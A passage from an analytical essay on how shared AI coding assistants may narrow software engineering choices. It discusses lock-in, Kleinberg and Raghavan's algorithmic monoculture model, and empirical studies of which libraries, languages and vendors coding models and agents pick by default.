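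Engineering cases are hard to judge because nobody developed the losing technology as far as the winner. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan says that light-water reactors were considered inferior to other designs and attributes their dominance largely to early adoption. But researchers can only estimate how well a rival design would have performed after the same decades of investment.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that one of Cowan's theoretical models describes a correctable error. In that model, people don't know how good a technology is until somebody tries it. Everyone learns from each trial, but each adopter picks whatever looks best so far, so a good technology that starts poorly may never get enough trials. This version of lock-in seems the most relevant to coding assistants. If most projects start with the library that an assistant suggests, few people learn how well the alternatives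 work.

A shared assistant could also help an industry leave a bad standard. The maker of a popular assistant can change what millions of new projects start with in a single release, whereas typists had no common source of advice that could change so quickly. Developers would still have to migrate existing projects.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Lock-in takes time to do harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe a cost that arises at once. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually fear it because all of them will fail together when conditions change, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. Their model is about hiring:

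1. Two firms want to hire one person each from the same pool. Candidates differ in value, but the firms cannot observe the values directly.
2. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The two evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but both firms get the same ranking from it, errors included.
3. The firms choose their methods before they know who will hire first. They then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Candidates always accept.

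For a worked case, let three candidates be worth 10, 5 and 0. Suppose rankings become less likely the more pairs of candidates they put in the wrong order, as in the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely if it comes from an evaluator and 0.46 times as likely if it comes from the algorithm. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average result is:

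| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gets more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their evaluators.

Whichever firm hires second bears the loss. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm, averaging 7.36 instead of 7.14. But if both firms use it, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list, which is worth 5.00 on average. With two evaluators, the second firm uses a list with different errors and averages 5.27. When two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is usually a better choice than the second name.

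Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the trap exists if rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Rankings in the Mallows model always meet both conditions. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. With fifteen candidates and one particular distribution of errors, sharing can even be better.

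The harm is often small. In the worked case, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another in which three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also show that under other assumptions the loss can be large enough to turn a positive total negative. For a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much value self-interested choices can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. How large the loss can be in other models of algorithmic monoculture remains open.

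Parts of the model fit engineering well. Teams choose their tools for their own reasons, and an assistant may well give better advice on a routine choice than a busy programmer would find alone. The assumption of identical rankings fits less well, because teams word their requests differently and give the assistant different code to work from. Several companies also supply AI models, although having several suppliers provides less independence if their models have the same defaults.

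The model's assumption that a hired candidate leaves the pool fits worst here, since one team's use of PostgreSQL does not prevent another from using it. If both firms in the example could hire the same person, each would average 7.36 with the algorithm and 7.14 without it, and the trap would disappear. Network effects would strengthen the case for sharing, since a tool, unlike a candidate in the model, can become more valuable when others choose it. The model applies better when one firm's choice makes the same choice less valuable to its rivals. If ten start-ups ask the same assistant which product to build and get the same answer, the first to launch may take most of the customers, and the rest would have done better with a different idea.

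### Five teams and one assistant

Even when any number of teams can use the same design, sharing a source of advice can also make it more likely that they all miss a better one. Suppose five teams face the same problem, and each would find the best design with probability 0.6 if it worked independently. The chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five instead follow an assistant that is right with probability 0.7, each team is more likely to find the best design, but all five miss it whenever the assistant is wrong, which is 30% of the time.

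If each team instead ignores the assistant with probability 0.2 and decides for itself, all five can still miss the best design, but almost only when the assistant is wrong (probability 0.3). A team then misses if it follows the assistant (0.8) or works alone and fails (0.2 × 0.4), a total probability of 0.88. The chance that all five miss is therefore about 0.3 × 0.88⁵, or 16%.

| | Each team finds the best design | All five miss it | At least one finds it |
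|---|---|---|---|
| Teams work independently | 60% | 1% | 99% |
| All follow the assistant | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Each team decides for itself with probability 0.2 | 68% | 16% | 84% |

Occasional independence lowers each team's success rate by two percentage points and nearly halves the chance that every team misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the teams want. If five unconnected companies each need a working login page, the average matters most, and they should follow the assistant. If one good design is enough because everyone can then use it, the last column matters more.

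The 1% chance that all five teams miss is probably too low, because engineers read the same forums and manuals even before assistants, so their choices weren't fully independent. Suppose each team follows a common forum half of the time, and the forum is also right 60% of the time. Each team still succeeds 60% of the time, but all five miss about 7% of the time. An assistant that replaced the forum for everyone would therefore raise the chance that all five miss from 7% to 30%, rather than from 1%.

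The last column gives the chance that all five teams end up with the best design if they can see and copy one another's results, recognise the best design once somebody has built it, and switch to it easily. The independent teams, which had the lowest individual success rate, now do much better than the others, at 99% against 70%. Copying makes variety more valuable because all five teams can use the best design if any one of them finds it.

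This works only if teams can see how well each other's choices worked, and often they can see only what the others chose. If there are two designs and the five independent teams all adopt the majority's choice, they will be right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the assistant. Seven teams would be right 71% of the time. Copying the majority recovers some of the benefit of independent judgement, but much less than comparing results does.

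When copying starts also matters. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents working on the same complex problem, in which the best choice for one part depended on the choices for the others. Agents copied a contact whose solution was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change. When information spread quickly through the network, results improved faster at first but ended up worse, because the agents soon all held the same fairly good solution and stopped searching in other directions. A slower network gave different solutions time to develop. Teams that ask the same assistant at the start of a project may have a similar but more severe problem, since they begin with the same solution.

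People can avoid this without working in isolation. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied who was connected to whom in groups of 16 people solving a problem in a laboratory. Tightly clustered connections led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. Teams might therefore benefit from sharing measurements and fault reports early and proposed designs somewhat later.

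### Projects that the default does not suit

The five teams had the same problem, so one design was best for all of them. Often, though, the best design depends on the project. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 90 have ordinary needs and 10 have to run for weeks without an internet connection. Unaided teams choose a suitable database 80% of the time for both kinds. An assistant's default suits all of the ordinary projects and none of the others. If every team uses the default, the number of good choices rises from 80 to 90. A test that reported only the average would therefore show an improvement, even though good choices among the 10 unusual projects fall from 8 to 0.

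Arthur gives a historical example of differing needs keeping two technologies in use. Cotton manufacturers used both ring-frames and spinning mules into the 1920s because they had access to different cotton. The ring-frame was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle a wider range.

A team that knows its needs are unusual can put them in the request. A team that does not realise which of its needs matter is at greater risk, and is also less likely to question a default. Makers of specialised tools face a related difficulty. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an applicant whom a shared algorithm ranks low may be rejected by every employer, and a good library that no assistant suggests could be passed over in much the same way.

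### Where each argument applies

The case for uniformity is strong for surface form, such as variable names, and there is little case against it, because naming a variable differently does not lead to a better program. The main exception is a name that carries meaning in a specialised field, which a generic name would hide. Most of the benefit arises within teams and companies, where people read one another's code, so convergence across the whole industry adds only a modest gain.

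The arguments for and against uniformity are both strongest for libraries and tools. Network effects, shared documentation and easier hiring favour popular products at every scale. But lock-in is a risk here too, especially with new products that few people have evaluated, and one fault can reach every project that shares a component. Standard interfaces between tools offer much of the benefit with less of this risk, because a team can replace the tools behind them.

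The case for variety is stronger for choices of approach. A team gains little from using the same prediction method as a stranger, but it may gain a lot if the stranger finds a better one. Exploration is most valuable where results are easy to compare and methods are easy to copy. A company with several teams working on similar problems can arrange both, so it is the closest real counterpart to the five-team example. Within a single small team, trying many approaches at once may not be worth the effort.

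Uniformity in architecture deserves the most caution. The consequences of an architectural choice appear slowly, so a shared mistake may spread widely before anyone can identify it, and correcting it is expensive. Needs also differ more between companies than within them, so an architecture that suits one firm's similar products can be a poor default for an industry.

No one is responsible for weighing these gains and losses across the industry. Burtch observes that audits of AI systems typically check whether a recommendation is correct, secure and maintainable for the person who receives it, and argues that they should also examine what happens when many people adopt the same acceptable recommendation. In the example of the five teams, an auditor comparing 70% with 60% would approve the assistant but overlook the 30% chance that all five miss the best design, because no single team's results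 would show it.

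## What coding assistants choose when nobody tells them

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested the defaults of eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight came out before 2025 and have since had several successors, so the results are better evidence that models favour particular libraries and languages than of which ones assistants pick today. Twist and colleagues also sent each request to the model alone, with no existing project for it to read.

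### Short tasks and new projects

One set of requests consisted of 525 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection with reference solutions. No task named a library that its reference solution used. Each model answered every task three times and was told to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Across all the tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries.

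Twist and colleagues see a lack of diversity in this, because more than 7,000 Python libraries have over 100,000 downloads. But the reference solutions to the same tasks use just 34 libraries, so by this count the models were no narrower than the references. How often each library appears is more informative. The reference solutions use NumPy in 220 of the 525 tasks, or 42%. The models used it in 39% to 71% of tasks, and seven of the eight used it more often than the references. Some of this use is probably unnecessary, since a task may ask only for the averages of a few lists of random integers, which Python can calculate without NumPy.

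Two features of the test raise the models' figures. The instructions required the models to use an external library, and Twist and colleagues counted a library if any of a model's three answers used it, whereas each task has only one reference solution. When they dropped the requirement for two of the models, the same libraries still dominated. Use of those libraries fell clearly only when they told the models to use just Python's standard library if possible. Counting across three answers still raises the models' figures, so the real gap between the models and the reference solutions is smaller than it looks.

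The number of libraries a model uses also depends on the questions. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. Each model used 26 to 35 external libraries, almost as many as in the test by Twist and colleagues, which had nearly five times as many tasks. However, some questions named a library, so the models did not always have a free choice. The median age of the external libraries was about eight years, and most were popular and well maintained.

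Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times for the initial code of five new Python projects. For the database project, every model used SQLAlchemy, a library that spares programmers from writing database queries by hand, in at least 99% of its answers. For a web server, 88% of all answers used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018 and was gaining users faster. The models' choices differed more for machine learning, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch and most of the others used TensorFlow most often.

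### Python where speed matters

In another test, Twist and colleagues let the models choose the programming language. They picked five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react with minimal delay. Programs in C++ or Rust usually run much faster than programs in Python. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs (58%), and no model used Rust. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models chose Python most often.

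When asked for a web server that must handle many requests at once, five of the eight models each used a single language in all 100 answers. Two always chose JavaScript, two Python and one Go. The effective number of languages is about 1.1 within the average model and about 2.6 when all the answers are pooled. Teams that all relied on one of these models would therefore have written nearly all their servers in the same language, while teams spread evenly over the eight would have used a mix of languages.

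Models also usually wrote code in a different language from the one they recommended. When Twist and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rank the best languages for this web server, Go came first on average and Python eighth. When they asked for the code, 2% of its answers used Go and 28% used Python. Across all models and projects, the language a model ranked highest was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Recommended libraries matched the ones used somewhat better, mainly for web scraping and distributed computing. A programmer who asks which language to use may therefore get a different answer from one who asks only for the program.

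Telling a model to rank the languages before writing any code brought its choices closer to its advice, but the effect on variety was mixed. Qwen-2.5-Coder used a wider mix of languages in four of the five projects, while GPT-4o-mini used a narrower mix in three. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini switched from Python in every answer to C++ in every answer, with no gain in variety. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini had mostly used JavaScript and Qwen-2.5-Coder had always used Python. After ranking the options, GPT-4o-mini used Go in 98% of answers and Qwen-2.5-Coder used it in 92%. The choices became more suitable, but they also made the two models more alike. Many newer models work through a problem before they answer, so they may show a similar effect without being told to rank the options, though nobody has shown this for tool choice.

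Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose each piece of text more randomly, had little effect. GPT-4o-mini used a slightly wider range of programming languages at higher temperatures, but Qwen-2.5-Coder did not.

### An agent in a project folder

An agent can read the project before it chooses, which might make its defaults less rigid. Ong and Vikati tested this with Claude Code in four small starter projects. They wrote 100 requests, such as "add user authentication", across 20 categories and gave each one to three Claude models three times, restoring the project after every answer.

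In some categories, Claude Code nearly always chose the same tool when it made a clear pick. GitHub Actions got 93.8% of the clear picks for CI/CD (automatically testing and releasing code when it changes), and Stripe got 91.4% for payments. Their shares of all answers were lower, at 84% and 71%, because some answers had no clear pick, often because Claude Code asked a question or requested permission first. But in 8 of the 20 categories, no product got half of the clear picks, and the leading tool for running background jobs got only 26%.

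All three runs of a request produced the same tool choice in 73% of cases, and two of the three did in another 25%. Two people who gave the same model the same request in the same project would therefore get the same tool roughly 80% of the time.

Amplifying, the firm that publishes these tests, sells makers of developer tools measurements of how often agents choose their products, along with advice on what to improve (Amplifying, 2026). It therefore benefits if those companies believe that agents' picks determine their sales. Its data also contain errors. Another instance of Claude Code read each answer and recorded the pick, and a manual check of 50 answers found these records about 85% accurate. However, Amplifying has published the raw answers and the code, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

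The closest thing to a replication comes from Armature, which also sells services to tool makers. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature ran Claude Code, Codex and the Cursor agent in 75 repositories and published 5,292 of its 16,893 sessions. The agents picked Stripe for nine in ten payment choices. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but they never picked it. Stripe's dominance thus appears in a larger set of projects and with agents from three companies.

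Both firms' database results are consistent with agents choosing PostgreSQL most of the time. Armature found that Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, won 66% of choices, while Neon was never the main pick in Amplifying's later test of Fable 5. These results aren't directly comparable, because Armature counts the company that supplies the database and Amplifying counts the database engine.

Academic researchers without products to sell have also found that models have strong favourites. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Google was among the providers models preferred. In Ong and Vikati's test, by contrast, models never picked a traditional cloud provider for deployment. The tests consistently show that choices are narrow, but they are less consistent about which providers benefit.

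### Agents from different companies

If rival agents had the same defaults, a team's choice of agent would make little difference. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) put the same 60 requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in five projects. The two agents had the same most common answer in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those, the answer was to write custom code instead of using a product, and in the seventh it was to use Grafana for collecting logs.

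They disagreed most about the software that runs JavaScript programs. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of answers, while Codex picked it in 13%. Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, for 27% of requests about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off without a new release), and Claude Code never did. Ong warns that this does not prove deliberate steering, since differences in documentation and training data could have the same result.

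The detailed figures for JavaScript tools make it possible to estimate how much a second agent adds to variety:

| Two teams that leave the choice open | Chance of the same pick |
|---|---|
| Both use Claude Code | 44% |
| Both use Codex | 32% |
| One uses each | 16% |

If teams were split evenly between the two agents, two random teams would make the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 44% if every team used Claude Code. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 30 answers per agent, and they come from the category where the agents differed most.

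Overall rates of agreement can mislead because they combine projects with different needs. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), the slides for the same study, breaks the results down by project. For storing passwords and keys, both agents' most common choice overall was custom code, but their most common choices matched in only one of the five projects. For scheduled tasks, their most common choices differed overall, but in the web application built with the Next.js framework both picked Vercel's scheduler, in 80% and 93% of answers.

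The three agents Armature tested picked the same vendor in 42% of cases. Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, so their choices may rest on different evidence even when they pick the same vendor. Amplifying compared Claude with two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, and reports that asking the same questions in English and Chinese led to different choices.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, by contrast, four agents from two companies made nearly all the same small choices about how to format data. Having several suppliers of agents appears to preserve some variety in products, but it may do much less to preserve it in unbranded conventions that few people think to discuss.

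### Winners that depend on the stack

Five months after the first Claude Code test, Amplifying reported results from giving the same requests to the newer model Fable 5. In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common pick depended on the project. Some of this variation is unavoidable. For example, Vitest tests JavaScript and pytest tests Python, so a Python project could not have used the JavaScript favourite. Only the remaining variation might suggest that the model tailors its advice and so leaves engineering practice varied.

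What matters for uniformity is whether projects of the same kind get the same answer, and here the overall figures can hide how narrow the choices are:

| Job | All projects | Next.js application | Python service | React application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database library | Drizzle 45% | Drizzle 93% | SQLAlchemy 73% | not tested |
| Sending email | Resend 52% | Resend 86% | custom code 60% | Resend 47% |
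| Testing | Vitest 59% | Vitest 80% | pytest 100% | Vitest 80% |
| File storage | Amazon S3 30% | Cloudflare R2 40% | Amazon S3 69% | Supabase Storage 33% |

Drizzle received less than half of the picks for database libraries overall but almost all of them in the Next.js application. Picks for file storage were fairly varied in two of the three projects. Amplifying used only one project of each type, so it is unclear whether a second Next.js application with different requirements would have received the same picks. If so, an assistant could make projects of the same type very similar while the industry as a whole still looked varied.

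### Favourites change with the model

Twist and colleagues found that models preferred old, established libraries, but newer models do not always do so. In Ong and Vikati's Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma as the database library in 79% of its picks and Drizzle, a younger rival, in 21%. Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. None of the three models picked Redux, long a standard way to manage data in web interfaces. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 chose Celery in 100% of its picks, while Opus 4.6 never chose it.

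These swings come from small samples, as each model answered at most 15 requests per category in a given project. However, the direction is consistent across several categories, and Drizzle kept its lead over Prisma with Fable 5, by 13 picks to one.

Between the February and July editions, the most common pick changed in 6 of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared. Some of these changes are weak evidence of competition between tools. The most common pick among database libraries overall changed from SQLModel to Drizzle, but SQLModel works only with Python and Drizzle only with JavaScript, so no project could have switched from one to the other. Within the Python project, however, SQLAlchemy did replace SQLModel as the most common pick.

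Even models of the same generation can differ. The training data for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ends in the same month. Amplifying compared the answers that each model usually gave to 248 requests. The two models agreed on whether to use a product or write custom code in 95% of cases, and on the exact tool in 80%. For an interface component library in the React application, Fable 5 chose Mantine, while Opus 4.8 chose shadcn/ui.

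Because assistants' defaults change when the model changes, projects that start in the same month may be very similar, while those that start a year apart differ. Existing software as a whole would then be more varied than any one month's new projects. Changing defaults also make permanent lock-in less likely, since a tool chosen for most new projects today can lose that position with the next model release. Lock-in can't be undone this way in Arthur's model, because each person's choice depends on the number of earlier adopters.

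### Custom code as the commonest answer

Fable 5 most often chose to write the feature itself. Custom code made up 163 of its 761 picks (21.4%), compared with 55 for GitHub Actions, the most popular product. This comparison slightly overstates the preference for custom code, which can be picked in many categories, while GitHub Actions competes in only one. The trend across models is more informative, with custom code's share on the same requests rising from 11% for Sonnet 4.5 to 12% for Opus 4.5, 14% for Opus 4.6 and 21% for Opus 4.8.

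The growth is uneven. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, whereas Fable 5 did so in 57% of its picks. For feature flags, the share rose only from 66% to 71% between the two models. Products that are hard to replace with a few hundred lines of code, such as Stripe, were picked no less often.

Exactly how often the assistants choose custom code is uncertain. Ong and Vikati reread 50 answers from the first test that they had classed as custom code and found that about 80% clearly were, while the rest were ambiguous. Armature found custom code in 19% of Claude Code's sessions and about 10% of those with Codex and Cursor, while Ong's comparison put Claude Code at 33% and Codex at 28%. The two firms asked for different features, which probably explains much of the gap. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding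 Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a plan for a controlled academic experiment on the same choice with Claude Code and Codex, but has no results yet.

More custom code means fewer projects share the same products, but the projects may still be alike, because one model may write much the same code for everyone. Amplifying sorted the custom answers from Fable 5 by their general design. All 16 caches shared one design, which keeps results in the program's own memory and discards them after a set time. Of the 32 custom systems for feature flags, 27 shared a label. Logins varied more. Their most common design covered only 9 of 28, partly because a web page and a Python service need different kinds of login.

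These labels are coarse. Two caches with the same label may differ in how they handle errors or when they delete old entries, and Amplifying did not measure how similar the programs were. The results of *Precedent or Intent?* make close similarity in the details plausible. A proper test would measure how much the model's caches for many projects differ from one another, then compare that with how much caches written by different programmers without AI differ. Without that comparison, the 16 caches could match because a small program has one sensible way to store results.

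If custom code turns out to be uniform, counts of shared products will understate how alike projects are. This uniformity would also differ from the kind that shared libraries create, because a popular library's maintainers can fix a fault for everybody with one release, while nobody maintains thousands of similar caches in separate projects. However, each team can change its own cache freely, so the caches may become less alike over time.

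Some of this custom code may also be temporary. In 53 of the 163 cases, Fable 5 named a product that could replace it later, and for all 16 caches that product was Redis. Teams that follow these notes as their projects grow will still end up with the same product. Amplifying's test ended with the model's answer, so it cannot show how many teams would follow them.

### From an assistant's pick to a finished project

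All of this evidence concerns the narrowness of suggestions, which is only the first step toward uniform practice. For comparison, none of these studies gave the same open requests to programmers working without an assistant. In one answer, Claude Code justified GitHub Actions by pointing out that the project was already on GitHub. Many programmers would reason the same way, so the 93.8% may mostly reflect what they would have chosen anyway. Drizzle's rise from 21% to 100% suggests more strongly that the assistant made a difference, because programmers' tastes are unlikely to have changed so completely in the few months between the two models' releases.

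The tests also fix in advance how much each request leaves open, which varies a great deal in practice. Armature tried to allow for this by writing requests in the style of four kinds of user, from beginners who describe only a symptom to engineers at large companies who add legal and purchasing requirements. A realistic average would require knowing how common each kind of request is. Users may also see alternatives to the assistant's pick. Netlify got no deployment picks in Ong and Vikati's test, but Claude Code recommended it as an alternative 67 times, and a programmer who reads the whole answer might prefer it.

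These defaults could affect many projects. In a December 2026 count, Amplifying found Claude Code's marker on 17.5% of new public pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub. But most proposed changes do not involve choosing a stack. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the libraries agents add to existing projects are mostly for testing and development, not for the running product. An assistant's choice of database or framework therefore probably matters most in a project's first days, when there is no earlier decision to follow.

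## Why models favour the same tools, and whether the preference reinforces itself

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes public code. The probability it gives each continuation comes to roughly match how often that continuation occurs in the collection, so a library that many projects import becomes a likely continuation in many contexts. Some languages are much more common in this data than others. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) report that The Stack v2, a public collection of code, holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust, and even less of OCaml. They suspect that the private collections used to train commercial models have similar proportions.

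The frequency of tools in the training data explains which one a model chooses most, but not why the model chooses it so often. Suppose 60% of the relevant examples use library A, 30% use B and 10% use C. A model that matched those proportions would suggest A 60% of the time, and its suggestions would be as varied as the code it learned from. Something besides frequency must therefore lead models to choose the most common tool more often than it appears in their training data.

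In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong considers training data the biggest influence on Claude Code's picks, partly because rewording a request left the pick unchanged about 76% of the time. This shows that the preferences are stable, but preferences acquired later in training would be stable too.

### Post-training and sampling settings

After the first stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and often on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal result is

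new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If all three libraries score the same, their shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. But if A scores 0.2 higher than the others and β is 0.1, A's share rises from 60% to 92%. A slight but consistent preference for the familiar answer can therefore remove most of the variety.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found a large difference of this kind in book reviews. Generative monoculture means that a model's output varies less than the human work it learned from. For 742 books, the researchers averaged the sentiment of up to ten reviews per book on a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviews averaged above 0.95 for 2.8% of the books. The share was 5.9% for Llama 2 before post-training, 44.7% for Vicuna, a version trained further on example answers, and 82.1% for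 Llama 2's chat version, which also had RLHF. Vicuna and the chat version learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review later research in *Narrowing the Horizon* and conclude that researchers have most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of narrower output. Wu and colleagues could not repeat their comparison for code because the open models they tried did not solve the problems. It is reasonable to infer from the results for prose that post-training also narrows tool choices, but their study does not test this.

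The settings used to run a model can narrow its choices again. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the example shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10%, but at 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%. Another setting, top-p, drops the least likely options. A top-p of 0.9 removes C, which raises A to 67% and B to 33%.

Raising the temperature does little once post-training has made one option dominant. If A has a probability of 99% and B has 1%, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves A with about 96%. This helps explain why higher temperatures barely widened the choice of programming languages in the tests by Twist and colleagues. Temperature also affects every word of the answer, not just the choice of tool. At 1.5 with no top-p limit, only 51% of reviews from Llama 2's chat version passed Wu and colleagues' check for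 coherent text.

### What an agent reads before it chooses

An agent's choice also depends on the text it receives along with the request. According to Ong, Claude Code's built-in instructions tell it to follow a project's conventions, use the libraries already there and never assume that a library is available, but don't name any framework or database. An empty project has no conventions to follow, so the agent relies on preferences from its training.

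Other instructions do name products, and many teams may share them. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 suggests Next.js, React and Tailwind, among others, for web interfaces. Vercel, which sells web hosting, publishes more than 40 React rules that several agents can load. Codex's cloud environment comes with TypeScript and Python tools installed and has no network access while it runs a task, so Codex may favour the tools already present. Ong did not test the environment's effect separately. Unlike preferences from training, these influences can change within days.

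### Human and generated solutions to the same problems

The best direct evidence that models make code less varied comes from the second half of the study by Wu and colleagues. They took 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 20 correct human-written Python solutions to each. They then generated 100 answers per problem with GPT-4 and 200 with Claude 3 Sonnet, enough to get at least 20 correct ones from each model.

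Wu and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to measure how much text the correct solutions shared. They also had GPT-3.5 describe each program and list the types of algorithm and data structure it used. They compared the descriptions using embeddings and the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, if one program uses sorting and a greedy method and another uses only sorting, their index is 0.5. They also measured running time and memory use.

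The generated solutions were more alike than the human ones in their text, descriptions and algorithms. The detector found an average overlap of zero among the human solutions on every problem, while nearly 80% of each program in one pair of GPT-4 solutions matched the other. GPT-4's solutions were also correct more than twice as often as the human ones, and tended to run faster and use less memory. But convergence on the best solution cannot fully explain the similarity, because Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions were also similar to one another and were less efficient than the human ones.

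The human score of zero probably exaggerates the difference in wording. Detectors of this type ignore matches below a minimum length, and some human contest solutions are only a few lines long. The result for algorithms does not have this problem, but it depends on GPT-3.5's broad labels, which scored 2.5 out of 3 for accuracy when Wu and colleagues checked 20 programs by hand.

A more important limit is that the human solutions came from many people, while each model answered the same request repeatedly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models' suggestions cover a narrow range, but weaker evidence about the finished work of programmers who each word their own request.

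Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 and top-p from 0.9 to 1 only partly reduced the gap. Wu and colleagues did not test whether other prompts would make the code more varied. They asked GPT-4 to act as a contest grandmaster, but only to see whether it would solve more problems, and it solved fewer. Their conclusion that prompts are not enough is based on the book reviews. Asking for a review in the style of a particular celebrity reduced the share of books with extremely positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the 2.8% for human reviews.

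### How alike rival models are

Using several models adds less variety to an industry if the models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that each model tends to repeat itself and that models from different companies also converge. They gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

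These similarities are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests, partly because answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model to compare answers that expressed different ideas but responded to the same request. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in Jiang and colleagues' study.

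Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas in 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time. The answers came from 43 models, and 90% of the answers compared time to a river. However, people have used this metaphor since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would choose it today.

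Jiang and colleagues could not establish why models from different companies resemble each other, but they suggest overlapping training data and training on text generated by other models as possible causes. Both could also affect code. However, they asked the models for prose, so their study cannot show how often rival coding assistants choose the same tool. The direct comparisons of coding agents, which are more relevant, found much more agreement on some choices than on others.

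### Better results in popular languages

Models may be better at using popular tools, as well as more likely to suggest them. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested this with 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. They asked five models to solve each one in nine languages and submitted the answers unchanged to the site's automatic judge. The Matthew effect is the tendency of those who already have much to gain more. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3, the most successful of the five:

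| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% |

Gu and colleagues count Go and Rust among the less popular languages and report an average gap of 44.8 percentage points between the popular and less popular groups for DeepSeek-V3. The pass rates in the table give a gap of only 28 points, nearly all of it from Erlang and Racket. Go and Rust average 74%, two points below the five popular languages. So for DeepSeek-V3, more public code made little difference once a language had tens of thousands of well-liked projects. The gap was larger for the weaker models. Qwen3-Turbo, for example, solved 37% of the problems in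 Python and 2% in Rust.

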